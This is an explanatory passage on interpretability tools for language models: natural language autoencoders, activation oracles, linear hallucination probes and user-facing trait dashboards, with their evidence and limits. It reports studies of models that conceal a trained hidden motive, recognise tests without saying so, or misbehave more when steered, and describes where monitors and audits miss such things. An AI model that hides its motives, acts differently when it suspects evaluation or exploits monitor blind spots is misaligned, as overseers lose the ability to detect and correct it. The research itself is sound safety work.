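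To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. Another language model then checked the explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. One positive explanation was enough to flag the whole response. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the checker on 97 percent of them.

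More than 5 percent of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent for real conversations on the company's website.

The comparison with real conversations matters because a single false mention of a test is enough to flag a response. If explanations falsely mentioned a test at 0.5 percent of tokens, checking 50 independent tokens per response would flag 22 percent of responses by chance. Few real conversations were flagged, so false alarms are unlikely to be that common, at least for ordinary text.

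The researchers also made the test prompts more realistic, which should make a model less suspicious. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations they tried. Strengthening or weakening a direction for "being tested" in the activations also moved the rate as expected.

This is good evidence that the NLA picks up something the model doesn't write down, but the percentages are hard to interpret. For SWE-bench, the checker counted explanations that only named the benchmark's format, and recognising a familiar kind of exercise is different from suspecting a trap. The method can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than reading the model's own text did, probably because the 50 tokens often didn't include the few sentences where the model mentioned its suspicion. The researchers advise using the figures only to compare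 one test with another.

### Searching for a hidden motive

A harder test is whether an NLA can help someone find a problem they don't already know about. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. This version had learned from fictional documents that reward models have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. It acted on these biases and concealed why.

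Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an investigating agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this motive. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases".

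This is a clear improvement, but about six out of seven investigations still failed. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. An NLA trained on a later layer named individual biases but never the motive behind them. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the biases, it did well with search alone, and the NLA added nothing.

### False details

The explanation for the carrot couplet contained a line about "wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which wasn't in the prompt. This is confabulation, a plausible but false statement in a readout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stays roughly the same throughout training. A description scores higher if it helps rebuild the activation, and a false detail may help if it points in roughly the right direction.

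The researchers had a language model split explanations into separate claims and check each against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, an explanation might correctly identify the subject but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

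A careful reader should trust themes over details and look for repetition. That is workable for a researcher but a lot to ask of a patient. The patient already knows that the question is about painkillers, which is a theme. They need to know whether the answer takes their kidney disease into account, and that is the kind of detail an NLA is more likely to get wrong.

All of these checks also concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. A claim about what the model was considering, such as "it suspects a test", can't be checked this way, so the researchers look for support from other methods before relying on such a claim.

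### The cost of reading one answer

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. An answer of 400 tokens has 400 activations at a single layer, so explaining all of them takes

400 × 500 = 200,000 tokens.

The verbalizer is as large as the model it describes, so explaining every token of the answer takes roughly 500 times as much computing as writing the answer did. The explanations would come to around 130,000 words, or about nine hours of reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, a length that agents routinely exceed. A text of that length would produce five million tokens of explanation.

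A user could read only the explanations for the sentence they care about. If an assistant's sentence about the notice period in a lease has 20 tokens, its explanations would run to 10,000 tokens and take almost half an hour to read. The tenant could find the notice period in the lease itself in less time. Another language model could summarize the explanations, but it might leave out the important line or repeat a false one.

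Training also takes a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the main stage used 16 GPUs for a day and a half, or 576 GPU hours. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained NLAs for several open models, and anyone can try these NLAs on Neuronpedia.

### Reading the activation or answering the question

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can add facts from its own training. If it is given an activation from the Kyoto question and outputs "yen", it may have decoded "yen" from the activation, or it may have decoded only "Kyoto" and inferred the currency. In the second case, its output is no evidence of how the assistant reached the same word.

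In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers convey privileged information, meaning information that someone can get only by looking inside a model, not by reading its input. They asked verbalizers about simple facts, such as a country's currency, and compared them with an ordinary copy of the same model that was given the text and the question but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained with LatentQA and the ordinary copy were each right 64 percent of the time on average. For Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy was right 68 percent of the time and the verbalizer 61 percent. Good results on questions like these therefore don't show that a verbalizer is reading the other model's reasoning.

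They then tested the verbalizers on facts that only the model under study had learned. They invented people, gave them tastes and home countries, and trained the model on their biographies. The verbalizers, which hadn't seen the biographies, scored zero on all six kinds of fact. In the reverse test, only the verbalizers had learned the biographies. The verbalizers named the facts in them 12 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the method and the kind of fact, even though the activations came from a model that had never learned them. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, but the pattern suggests that the verbalizers were drawing on their own training.

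Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results with more varied training. On their own version of the invented-people test, their oracles for open models reached about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent without training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. The secret-word game is stronger evidence that oracles can read something beyond the text, because the secret word never appears in the text.

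Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs. Anthropic's researchers suspect that an NLA is less able to add its own inferences, because it receives only one activation and no question, but they accept that it could still describe things the activation doesn't contain. If an explanation linked an assistant's sentence to clause 14, the tenant couldn't be sure whether the link came from the assistant or the verbalizer.

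### Whether an oracle knows when it is right

Wrong answers would do less damage if they came with low confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using the secret-word game with four oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each method had 6,000 trials per oracle, covering every combination of 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three ways of asking the question.

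The simplest method, prompting the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, was useless. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B output "100" almost every time, though only 22 percent of its answers were right. The oracle for Qwen3.6 27B gave higher ratings, on average, when its answers were wrong.

Asking the same question 20 times and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence worked better. Without tuning, this estimate differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 6 to 18 percentage points, depending on the oracle. The method takes 20 times as much computation.

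The best method gives the oracle a list of possible answers and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. Listing the 20 candidate words in this way raised the Gemma oracle's accuracy from 22 to 59 percent. When the oracles wrote freely, they often gave useless answers such as "secret" or "password". For all four oracles, the more confident half of the answers was right at least 90 percent of the time.

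Some questions about an assistant have only a few possible answers, such as whether it took a patient's kidney disease into account. The same method might work for these questions, but hidden words are an unusually clean test. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study of safety tasks in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check.

### Oracles that learn not to report something

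Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will have to read can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3 8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained oracles on the activations of these versions. An oracle trained on the version that hides "leaf" became worse at finding that word, though it might have been expected to specialise in it.

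In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. The rate was 71 percent for oracles trained on a version with a different hidden word, and 35 percent for those trained on a version with the same word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

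The information still reached the oracle. A simple classifier could identify the hidden word from the oracle's own activations, and undoing the training in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it left a trace in every training example but was never part of a correct answer.

The effect was smaller for models that refused to give hints, and the study covers one base model and five words. But it shows that when an oracle doesn't report something, that is weak evidence of its absence. If a provider trained an oracle on its own assistant and the oracle reported no hidden bias, the assistant could have none, or its bias could be so constant that the oracle had learned to leave it out.

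### Describing the difference between two models

Researchers can look for something that is always present in a model by comparing the model with an earlier version that lacks it. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's on the same text leaves mainly what changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's released NLAs for four open models can describe such differences, although the NLAs were trained only on single activations.

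The first test used word arithmetic inside one model, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Across some 30,000 combinations, a single explanation named the expected word ("queen" in this example) 80 to 87 percent of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when explanations of the last word alone never named the expected word, explanations of the combination did so 77 to 82 percent of the time. The NLA was therefore responding to the arithmetic and not just producing words related to one of the inputs. It may still have used its own knowledge to get from the combination to "queen".

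The team then subtracted the activations of an original model from those of versions trained to hide a word. The NLAs recovered the word for most of these versions, and training the NLAs further on such differences improved the results. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so an auditor could run this check without a revealing question. The NLAs also worked on lightly retrained versions of their original models, though noticeably less well for the largest model.

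A provider could use such a comparison before replacing the model behind a product, since users can't see what an update has changed. But it would need more than an NLA. NLAs detected harmful tendencies caused by narrow training on things like bad medical advice better than a method that used only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing tools for comparing models.

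## Detectors for single properties, and displays that show them to users

An activation verbalizer can write hundreds of words about a single activation. Someone who only wants to know whether an answer may be wrong needs much less, and a linear probe, a classifier that turns an activation into one number, can provide it. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's work on detecting harmful prompts.

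### How a linear probe works

Suppose a provider wants to detect false statements. It could build a probe in five steps:

1. Collect many statements that the model wrote, and have people or another model label each one true or false.
2. Record the model's activation h at one layer for each statement.
3. Fit a list of weights w, one for each number in the activation, and a constant b, so that p = sigmoid(w · h + b) is close to 1 for false statements and close to 0 for true ones.
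4. Choose a threshold for p, such as 0.6, above which the user gets a warning.
5. Calculate p for each new token as the model writes.

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers and a probe has w = (0.5, −1) and b = 1. For h = (4, 2), the sum is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which gives p = 0.73 and a warning. For h = (2, 4), the sum is 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, which gives p = 0.12 and no warning. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

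For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe needs 4,096 multiplications to score one token, about two million times fewer than the model needs to process it. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that its probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while the model took 4.3 seconds to write its answer. The activation is available before the software picks the next token, so a probe could trigger a warning before the user sees the text.

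Probes are fast, but each one covers a single property, which someone has to choose and label in advance. A probe for invented citations may therefore miss a dangerous dose. A probe also outputs only a score, such as 0.73, which doesn't show which step went wrong.

More complicated detectors don't seem to do much better than simple ones. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared a simple probe with twelve alternatives on models of about 7 billion parameters. The simple probe matched or beat all twelve, with an AUC of 0.952. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false example a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Almost the whole signal was a shift between the average activation for false examples and the average for true ones. When the researchers removed that one direction,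 detection fell to chance.

They used paired examples under controlled conditions, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversations. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss patterns that a small neural network can find. But Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that such networks added little when given the raw activations and generally did worse than linear probes on unfamiliar datasets.

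### Invented names, dates and citations

Hallucinations are false details that a model invents. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to catch them as they appear, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They focused on entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear start and end in the text. A probe can therefore score it immediately, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

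The researchers got training data by asking open-weight models for long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. They also added some short trivia answers, for a total of about 25,000 examples.

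In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. The researchers therefore trained the probe in two overlapping stages. At first it had to give every token of a false entity a high score, and later a high score on any one token was enough. They also built a version that adds a small set of trained weights to the model itself. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so they penalised changes to its output.

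The table shows how many errors each method caught in Llama 3.3 70B's answers when the method was set to wrongly flag 10 percent of correct items. Semantic entropy is an older method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Test | Linear probe | Probe with added weights | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 65% | 72% | 39% |
| Long medical answers | 65% | 71% | 26% |
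| Short trivia answers | 86% | 95% | 55% |
| Mathematics problems | 69% | 65% | 40% |

The probes generalized to medical and mathematics test questions, though their training data contained neither. They also take much less computation than semantic entropy, which requires generating every answer several times.

For long answers, though, the false-alarm rate applies to each entity. If an answer contains 20 correct names and dates, and false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. By comparison, the hypothetical readout in the 1,000-answer example wrongly flagged only 10 percent of correct answers. But a flag on one date is quicker to check than a flag on a whole answer.

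The labels are imperfect too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84 percent. When the team inserted known errors into text based on Wikipedia, Claude found 81 percent of them but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities. Labeling errors may therefore explain some of the probe's apparent false alarms and some of its apparent successes.

A more basic limitation is that many errors don't involve an invented entity. "Ibuprofen is safe for people with kidney disease" names a real drug and a real illness but makes a false claim about how they relate. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge their method doesn't target such errors, although the mathematics result suggests the probes detect more than invented names.

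The researchers also had the software stop an answer and write "I don't know" whenever a token's score was too high. Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80 percent of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Stopping the risky answers made the rest more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers concluded that their probes weren't reliable enough for production.

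### Checking an answer against a document

A tenant who uploads a lease for an assistant to summarize needs to know whether the summary matches the lease. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a detector designed to check this without the assistant's activations. A second model, called the observer, reads the document, the question and the finished answer. A linear probe then uses the average of the observer's activations over the answer's tokens to estimate the probability that some part of the answer has no support in the document.

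The observer can be a small open-weight model, and it can check answers from any assistant, including a closed one. Obeso and colleagues had already found that a probe trained on one model can detect hallucinations in another model's text, with an AUC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. This suggests that much of what such probes detect is whether the text looks false to a model reading it. A probe on an observer can detect only that, so its result may be a good warning but doesn't reveal the assistant's own reasoning.

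Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on 15,090 answers in which people had marked unsupported passages, then tested them on 2,700 more from six models. The probes' AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894 with observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the same observers whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave an AUC between 0.418 and 0.728. The activations evidently contained information that was missing from the observers' replies.

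The probes did worst on summaries, the task the tenant needs, with an AUC of 0.770 to 0.838. They also give only one score per answer, so a warning wouldn't show the tenant which sentence to check. Another detector, which uses only the text, can mark individual passages, and averaging its score with the probe's raised the AUC to 0.924. The observer can read at most 4,096 tokens (fewer than 3,000 words), and many leases are longer.

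Here too, the detector performs worse when errors are rare. About 35 percent of the test answers contained something unsupported. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors that the detector catches. At the default threshold, it was 0.74 to 0.76 for all models together, but only about 0.40 for the two models with error rates near 10 percent. Today's assistants may make such errors less often than the models in this test, so the overall figures probably overstate how well the detector would work on them.

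### Why a probe can fail on new questions

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to estimate whether a model's answers were reliable, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar material. They scored each probe on how well it ranked answers by reliability, where 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is no better than random.

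On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the better probes scored 0.63 when trained on questions from the same dataset as the test, 0.46 when trained on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on one dataset for a different task. The probability the model assigned to its answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57. When the test questions came from a dataset not used in training, only one probing method did better than this probability, and only in the easiest of the four settings.

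On long answers, the same probe fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, and the model's own probability was useless too. Part of the problem was how the researchers scored the answers. When they used a language model as the judge instead of an automatic comparison with a reference text, the probe lost somewhat less accuracy. Training the probe on the judge's labels also helped.

Stacey and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the failures. A new probe trained on the unfamiliar dataset worked well, so the activations still contained information about errors. But the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones had changed, and the old probe was still measuring the old direction.

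This is hard to reconcile with the medical and mathematics results of Obeso and colleagues. Their training questions covered many subjects, and the medical test also called for long answers full of checkable details, so it may not have differed much from the training data. That doesn't explain the success on mathematics. The two studies also labelled different things, one whole answers and the other mostly single entities.

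A provider could train a separate probe for each kind of question. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labelled answers were enough to get most of the performance on familiar questions, so each probe would need little labelling. The provider would still have to recognise the kind of question a user asked, and some requests wouldn't fit any kind that had a probe.

A probe's performance also depends on how the model answers. Srey and colleagues asked two models to give a short explanation with their answers to multiple-choice questions. The models were as accurate as before, but the probes generally became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer reasoning partly restored the probes' performance. A provider would therefore have to test a probe with the amount of reasoning its assistant uses in practice.

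### Using probes in a product

Probes also need maintenance. When Rathmayr and colleagues ran a model at a different numerical precision from the one used to train the probe, the probe's AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Providers often reduce precision to make models cheaper to run. Each change in precision or new version of the model would require new tests and perhaps a new probe.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly used probes to monitor models as they run. The paper's system, developed at Goodfire, also tries to correct the model's errors. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer from Gemma 3 12B, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination. If the second probe's score is high, the software asks the model in a separate conversation to keep, retract or correct the claim, and can then put the result into the answer.

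The researchers also trained Gemma to make better corrections, using two more probes to score its attempts. This was about 90 times cheaper than having a larger model check each correction on the web. They report 58 percent fewer hallucinations overall. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model hallucinating less in the first place, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from having corrections in the text, which made later mistakes less likely. Most of the benefit therefore disappears if the provider turns the probes off.

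Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. In this system, the probes that scored the corrections during training read the activations of the original, unchanged model. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Users of such a system wouldn't know which parts of an answer it had doubted unless the product showed them.

### A dashboard of the chatbot's guesses about its user

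A probe can also detect what a model has inferred about the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) were the first to show users such a readout, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Their dashboard sat beside a chat window and showed the model's current guess at the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with its confidence as a percentage.

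Real conversations labelled with these details were hard to find, so the researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user played a given role. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and trained the probe on the activation at that sentence's last token. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the trait.

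Users could also change the guesses. If someone set their gender to male, the software added a direction for "male" to the activations and the chatbot wrote a new answer. The researchers tested this on 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched two answers to their settings in at least 93 percent of cases. In one example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

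Nineteen people then used the system to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried an ordinary chat window, the dashboard alone and the dashboard with controls, and said what they were thinking as they went. After six messages, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. A display that showed "adult woman with a degree" for everyone would have done better, with at least 82 percent right, because all the participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women.

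Over whole conversations, the guesses were right more often for men (70 percent) than for women (59 percent). But a guess that is wrong about the user can still accurately show what the model has inferred. One man saw on the display that the chatbot had taken him for a woman, which explained why it was recommending dresses, and the display offered him a way to fix the answer.

The controls matter because they let ordinary users intervene themselves. Participants changed one trait, compared the answers and found biases that the researchers hadn't expected. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three participants noticed that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

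Participants wanted to see the guesses (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0). Many trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were right, and some trusted it less after discovering stereotypes. The sample was small, most participants had a background in science or technology, and the chatbot used Llama 2 13B, now an old model. The study shows that people can use such a display to find problems, but it didn't measure how often they would do so on their own.

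### Predicting a chatbot's personality

Some services let people design a chatbot by describing the personality they want. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested whether a readout of the model's activations could help users predict the personality they would get. They had Llama 3.2 3B write responses that expressed a trait, such as empathy, and others that expressed its opposite. They then subtracted the average activation for the second group from the average for the first to get a direction for the trait. Their software measured how strongly the activation at the end of a user's description pointed in that direction.

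Eighty people in the United States each designed a chatbot for emotional support. They predicted how strongly it would show each of 16 traits, such as honest or sycophantic, and then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the trait scores in a circular chart before chatting. They could change their chatbot's description at any time.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that appeared in the scores. One other trait never appeared. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and less serious. Their predictions still correlated with the scores, so they weren't guessing at random.

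"Misjudged" here means that a prediction differed from the activation score. Nobody checked which of the two better described the chatbot's replies. The scores also tracked some traits poorly. When the researchers asked for descriptions with a set level of a trait, that level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other traits, but only a little over half for sycophancy and 34 percent for hallucination. Participants also rated each pair of opposites on one scale from 0 to 10, and converting those coarse ratings may have exaggerated the differences between predictions and scores.

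People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.1. But those who saw it wrote 1.6 versions of their description on average, the same as those who didn't, and the two groups' chatbots had similar scores. Those who saw it were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

Participants reported more trust in the chatbot with the chart than without it (5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.1). This should worry designers, because higher trust without better understanding could leave users worse off. Earlier experiments found something similar for visible written reasoning. The evidence from this study is weak, though, because the difference in trust was the only significant one among ten comparisons, and trust increased no more over the session with the chart than without it.

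One participant had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, the chart indicated that these were weak, and the chatbot then gave false information. The designers had hoped to provide this kind of warning, but a single case doesn't show that the score was reliable.

### Following a chatbot over a conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can also change as a conversation goes on. In a larger 2026 experiment, Karny and colleagues tested a chart that updates after every message and a second panel that shows how one chosen trait has changed. They used Llama 3.1 8B and six pairs of traits, including toxic and respectful, romantic and platonic, and sycophantic and honest.

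Each of the 246 participants had two sessions. In both, they read the chatbot's instructions, predicted its traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated how it had behaved. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. In the second, 81 people again saw none, 85 saw a fixed chart based only on the instructions, and 80 saw the changing chart. Some participants talked to a helpful assistant and others to an opinionated character willing to play roles.

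In the first session, people's ratings differed from the activation scores by 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from −1 to 1, and chatting didn't bring the two closer. In the second session, the charts reduced the difference modestly (an effect size of 0.36). A randomly chosen person with a chart would give ratings closer to the activation scores than a randomly chosen person without one roughly 60 percent of the time. The changing chart was somewhat better than the fixed one, and most of the benefit came with the role-playing character, whose scores varied more.

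Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, although their ratings hadn't become more accurate. Their trust also rose. So showing people a readout doesn't necessarily raise their trust, even though it did in the 2025 experiment.

However, the study measured the accuracy of participants' ratings against the same scores that the charts displayed, so someone who copied the chart from memory would have done well whether or not the scores were right. The researchers reply that participants had to combine many readings over a whole conversation, which takes more than copying. That is true of the changing chart, but participants could have followed the scores without understanding the chatbot.

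One participant, who asked for advice on making friends and finding work as an audiobook narrator, ignored the chart and found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". The activation score for empathy was negative throughout, so the researchers count this among the worst judgments in the study. They argue that a trait can influence a model without being visible in its text. That argument makes sense for sycophancy, since a reader can't always tell whether a model has distorted the facts to please them. It is less convincing for empathy, because a kind reply is arguably what the user wanted.

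Before the experiment, the researchers checked that the scores rose and fell as expected with instructions and messages designed to bring out each trait. They would also need independent people to judge the conversations to find out whether the chart or the participant was right. Another experiment could test whether users with a chart make better decisions, such as rejecting flattering but bad advice.

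### Inferred traits and privacy

Seven of the 19 people who tried the 2024 dashboard worried about their privacy, and some of them thought companies might use the inferred traits for targeted advertising. Five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses. One said she would still rather see and adjust them than have them stay invisible.

A model would still make guesses about its user if the display were hidden. The software normally discards the model's activations, but a probe turns a pattern in them into a labelled statement such as "low socioeconomic status, 85 percent". A provider could store that statement, link it to the user's account or have to give it to a court. The provider could reduce the risk by calculating the guesses only when the user asks and deleting them afterwards.

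Correcting the display can also be unpleasant. One participant pointed out that someone with little money might not enjoy having to set their own status to low. The display is also limited to categories that its designers have managed to train. The researchers planned to include non-binary users but dropped the category, partly because their training conversations mixed up gender identity and sexual orientation.

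### What users can see today

No major assistant appears to show users a readout from its activations. Karny and colleagues wrote in 2026 that current chat interfaces show only the model's text output.

More tools are available for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, the website with demonstrations of the J-lens and attribution graphs, also lets people search for features and strengthen or weaken them. Another demonstration there tracks the "Assistant Axis", a direction that indicates how far a model has moved from its usual helpful character. Karny and colleagues think one axis is not enough to judge a chatbot's behaviour, and they describe the site as mainly for researchers and others with technical knowledge.

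Programmers can also build their own detectors. Obeso and colleagues have published their labelled answers, and Stacey and colleagues offer software for testing whether a probe still works on unfamiliar questions. These tools need a model whose activations the programmer can record. The observer method of Rathmayr and colleagues is the most practical for users of a closed assistant, because it needs only the document, the question and the answer. Their code and trained probes are public, but using them takes some programming and a suitable graphics card.

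## Checking that a reading is right, and reading a whole task

When a chart shows a negative empathy score for a chatbot that its user finds kind, checking whether the score is right takes evidence from outside the chart. A word list, a circuit or a sentence from a verbalizer also needs outside evidence before anyone relies on it. An assistant that works for an hour produces far more to check than a single answer does.

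### Why there is no answer key

Some detectors are easy to score. If a probe flags a date as false, anyone can look up the date. But this only tests whether the probe detects errors in the text, not whether it detects what the model represents as true.

A readout such as "the model suspects a test" is harder to score because there is no known answer to check it against. The model's own statement may be unfaithful, and the activations are what the readout is supposed to interpret. "Suspects" also describes a human state, which may not exactly match any state in the model.

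Researchers therefore collect indirect evidence. Suppose a method produces "Japan" from the activations for the Kyoto question. Five kinds of evidence, very roughly from weakest to strongest, could support the view that Japan was an intermediate step:

1. Correlation: "Japan" appears for questions about Japanese cities and not for other questions.
2. Intervention: swapping Japan for Mexico changes the answer to "peso".
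3. Prediction: the reading correctly forecasts how the model will answer new questions, including some it will get wrong.
4. Agreement: a method that works in a different way also finds Japan.
5. Recovery: the method finds things that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Correlation doesn't show whether the model uses what the method found. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) examined this in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Using a sparse autoencoder, Munigety found fifteen features that each responded much more strongly when one particular name was the right answer.

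Removing such a feature reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73, so the feature did contribute. But when Munigety removed all fifteen at once, the model still got 98 percent of the sentences right. The features that distinguished most sharply between names tended to affect the answer less, though fifteen features are too few to show a general rule.

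**Intervention** can show that a part of the model matters without showing how much. Barez and colleagues propose separate scores for whether a part is necessary and whether it is sufficient:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the part) / (original performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the part active) / (original performance)

Suppose a model scores 80 on a task, 60 without a certain circuit, and 72 with only that circuit. The circuit's necessity is 0.25 (20/80) and its sufficiency is 0.9 (72/80). The circuit alone can achieve most of the model's score, but the model has another way to do the task. Barez and colleagues report that researchers rarely find a circuit that is small, necessary and sufficient at once. They recommend checking that the intervention leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, and comparing its effect with that of removing random parts of the same size.

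Models can also compensate for damage, so removing a part may have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists this self-repair among the reasons that interventions don't give clean results.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show why the comparison with random changes matters. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts them from the model's system card. In 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, the model showed none, but in over 80 percent of them its output stated a suspicion that the scenario was a test. Researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the activations for a sentence describing a scenario as fictional and those for a sentence describing it as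 real.

When the researchers pushed the activations away from these directions, the model mentioned tests less often. With some directions it also misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios, though the rate was between 0 and 5 percent in most settings. Random directions had neither effect, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't explain the results. But the chosen directions could still have a side effect of their own. For example, pushing away from them might make the model treat the scenario as a different kind of text and so take harm less seriously. Google DeepMind's team calls this the core difficulty in such experiments.

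**Prediction** on new inputs guards against cherry-picked examples. In Munigety's experiment, the attention head with the largest effect kept nearly all of that effect when the sentences were reworded. The features still responded to the right names, but removing them changed the answer less than before. A monitor could therefore keep detecting a concept after it had lost most of its influence on the output. This result comes from one task in a small, old model, and nobody knows how common the pattern is in current assistants.

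Henry cites an older failure in which a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to encode a single concept until researchers tried a different dataset. Even a reading that predicts correctly may have the mechanism wrong, and the same is true of the explanations that models write themselves.

Agreement between methods helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two methods each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20 percent of the time. Both are wrong 4 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time if they share every error, in which case the second method adds nothing. When an attribution graph supported a verbalizer's account of the rigged calculator, the agreement was informative because the two methods work very differently. It would have been much less informative if the verbalizer had learned its descriptions from such graphs.

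**Recovery** comes closest to checking a reading against a known answer, because the researchers know what they put into the model. Google DeepMind's post describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a hidden goal into a model and had other researchers look for it without knowing what it was. The test of natural language autoencoders on a planted motive used the same approach, and at most 15 percent of investigations succeeded.

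Planted goals may not resemble those that arise in ordinary training. They may leave unusually strong traces. Testing on them may also make a flawed method look reliable. The post gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on models that write such admissions but miss a model that deceives people without writing them.

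### Several explanations for one small network

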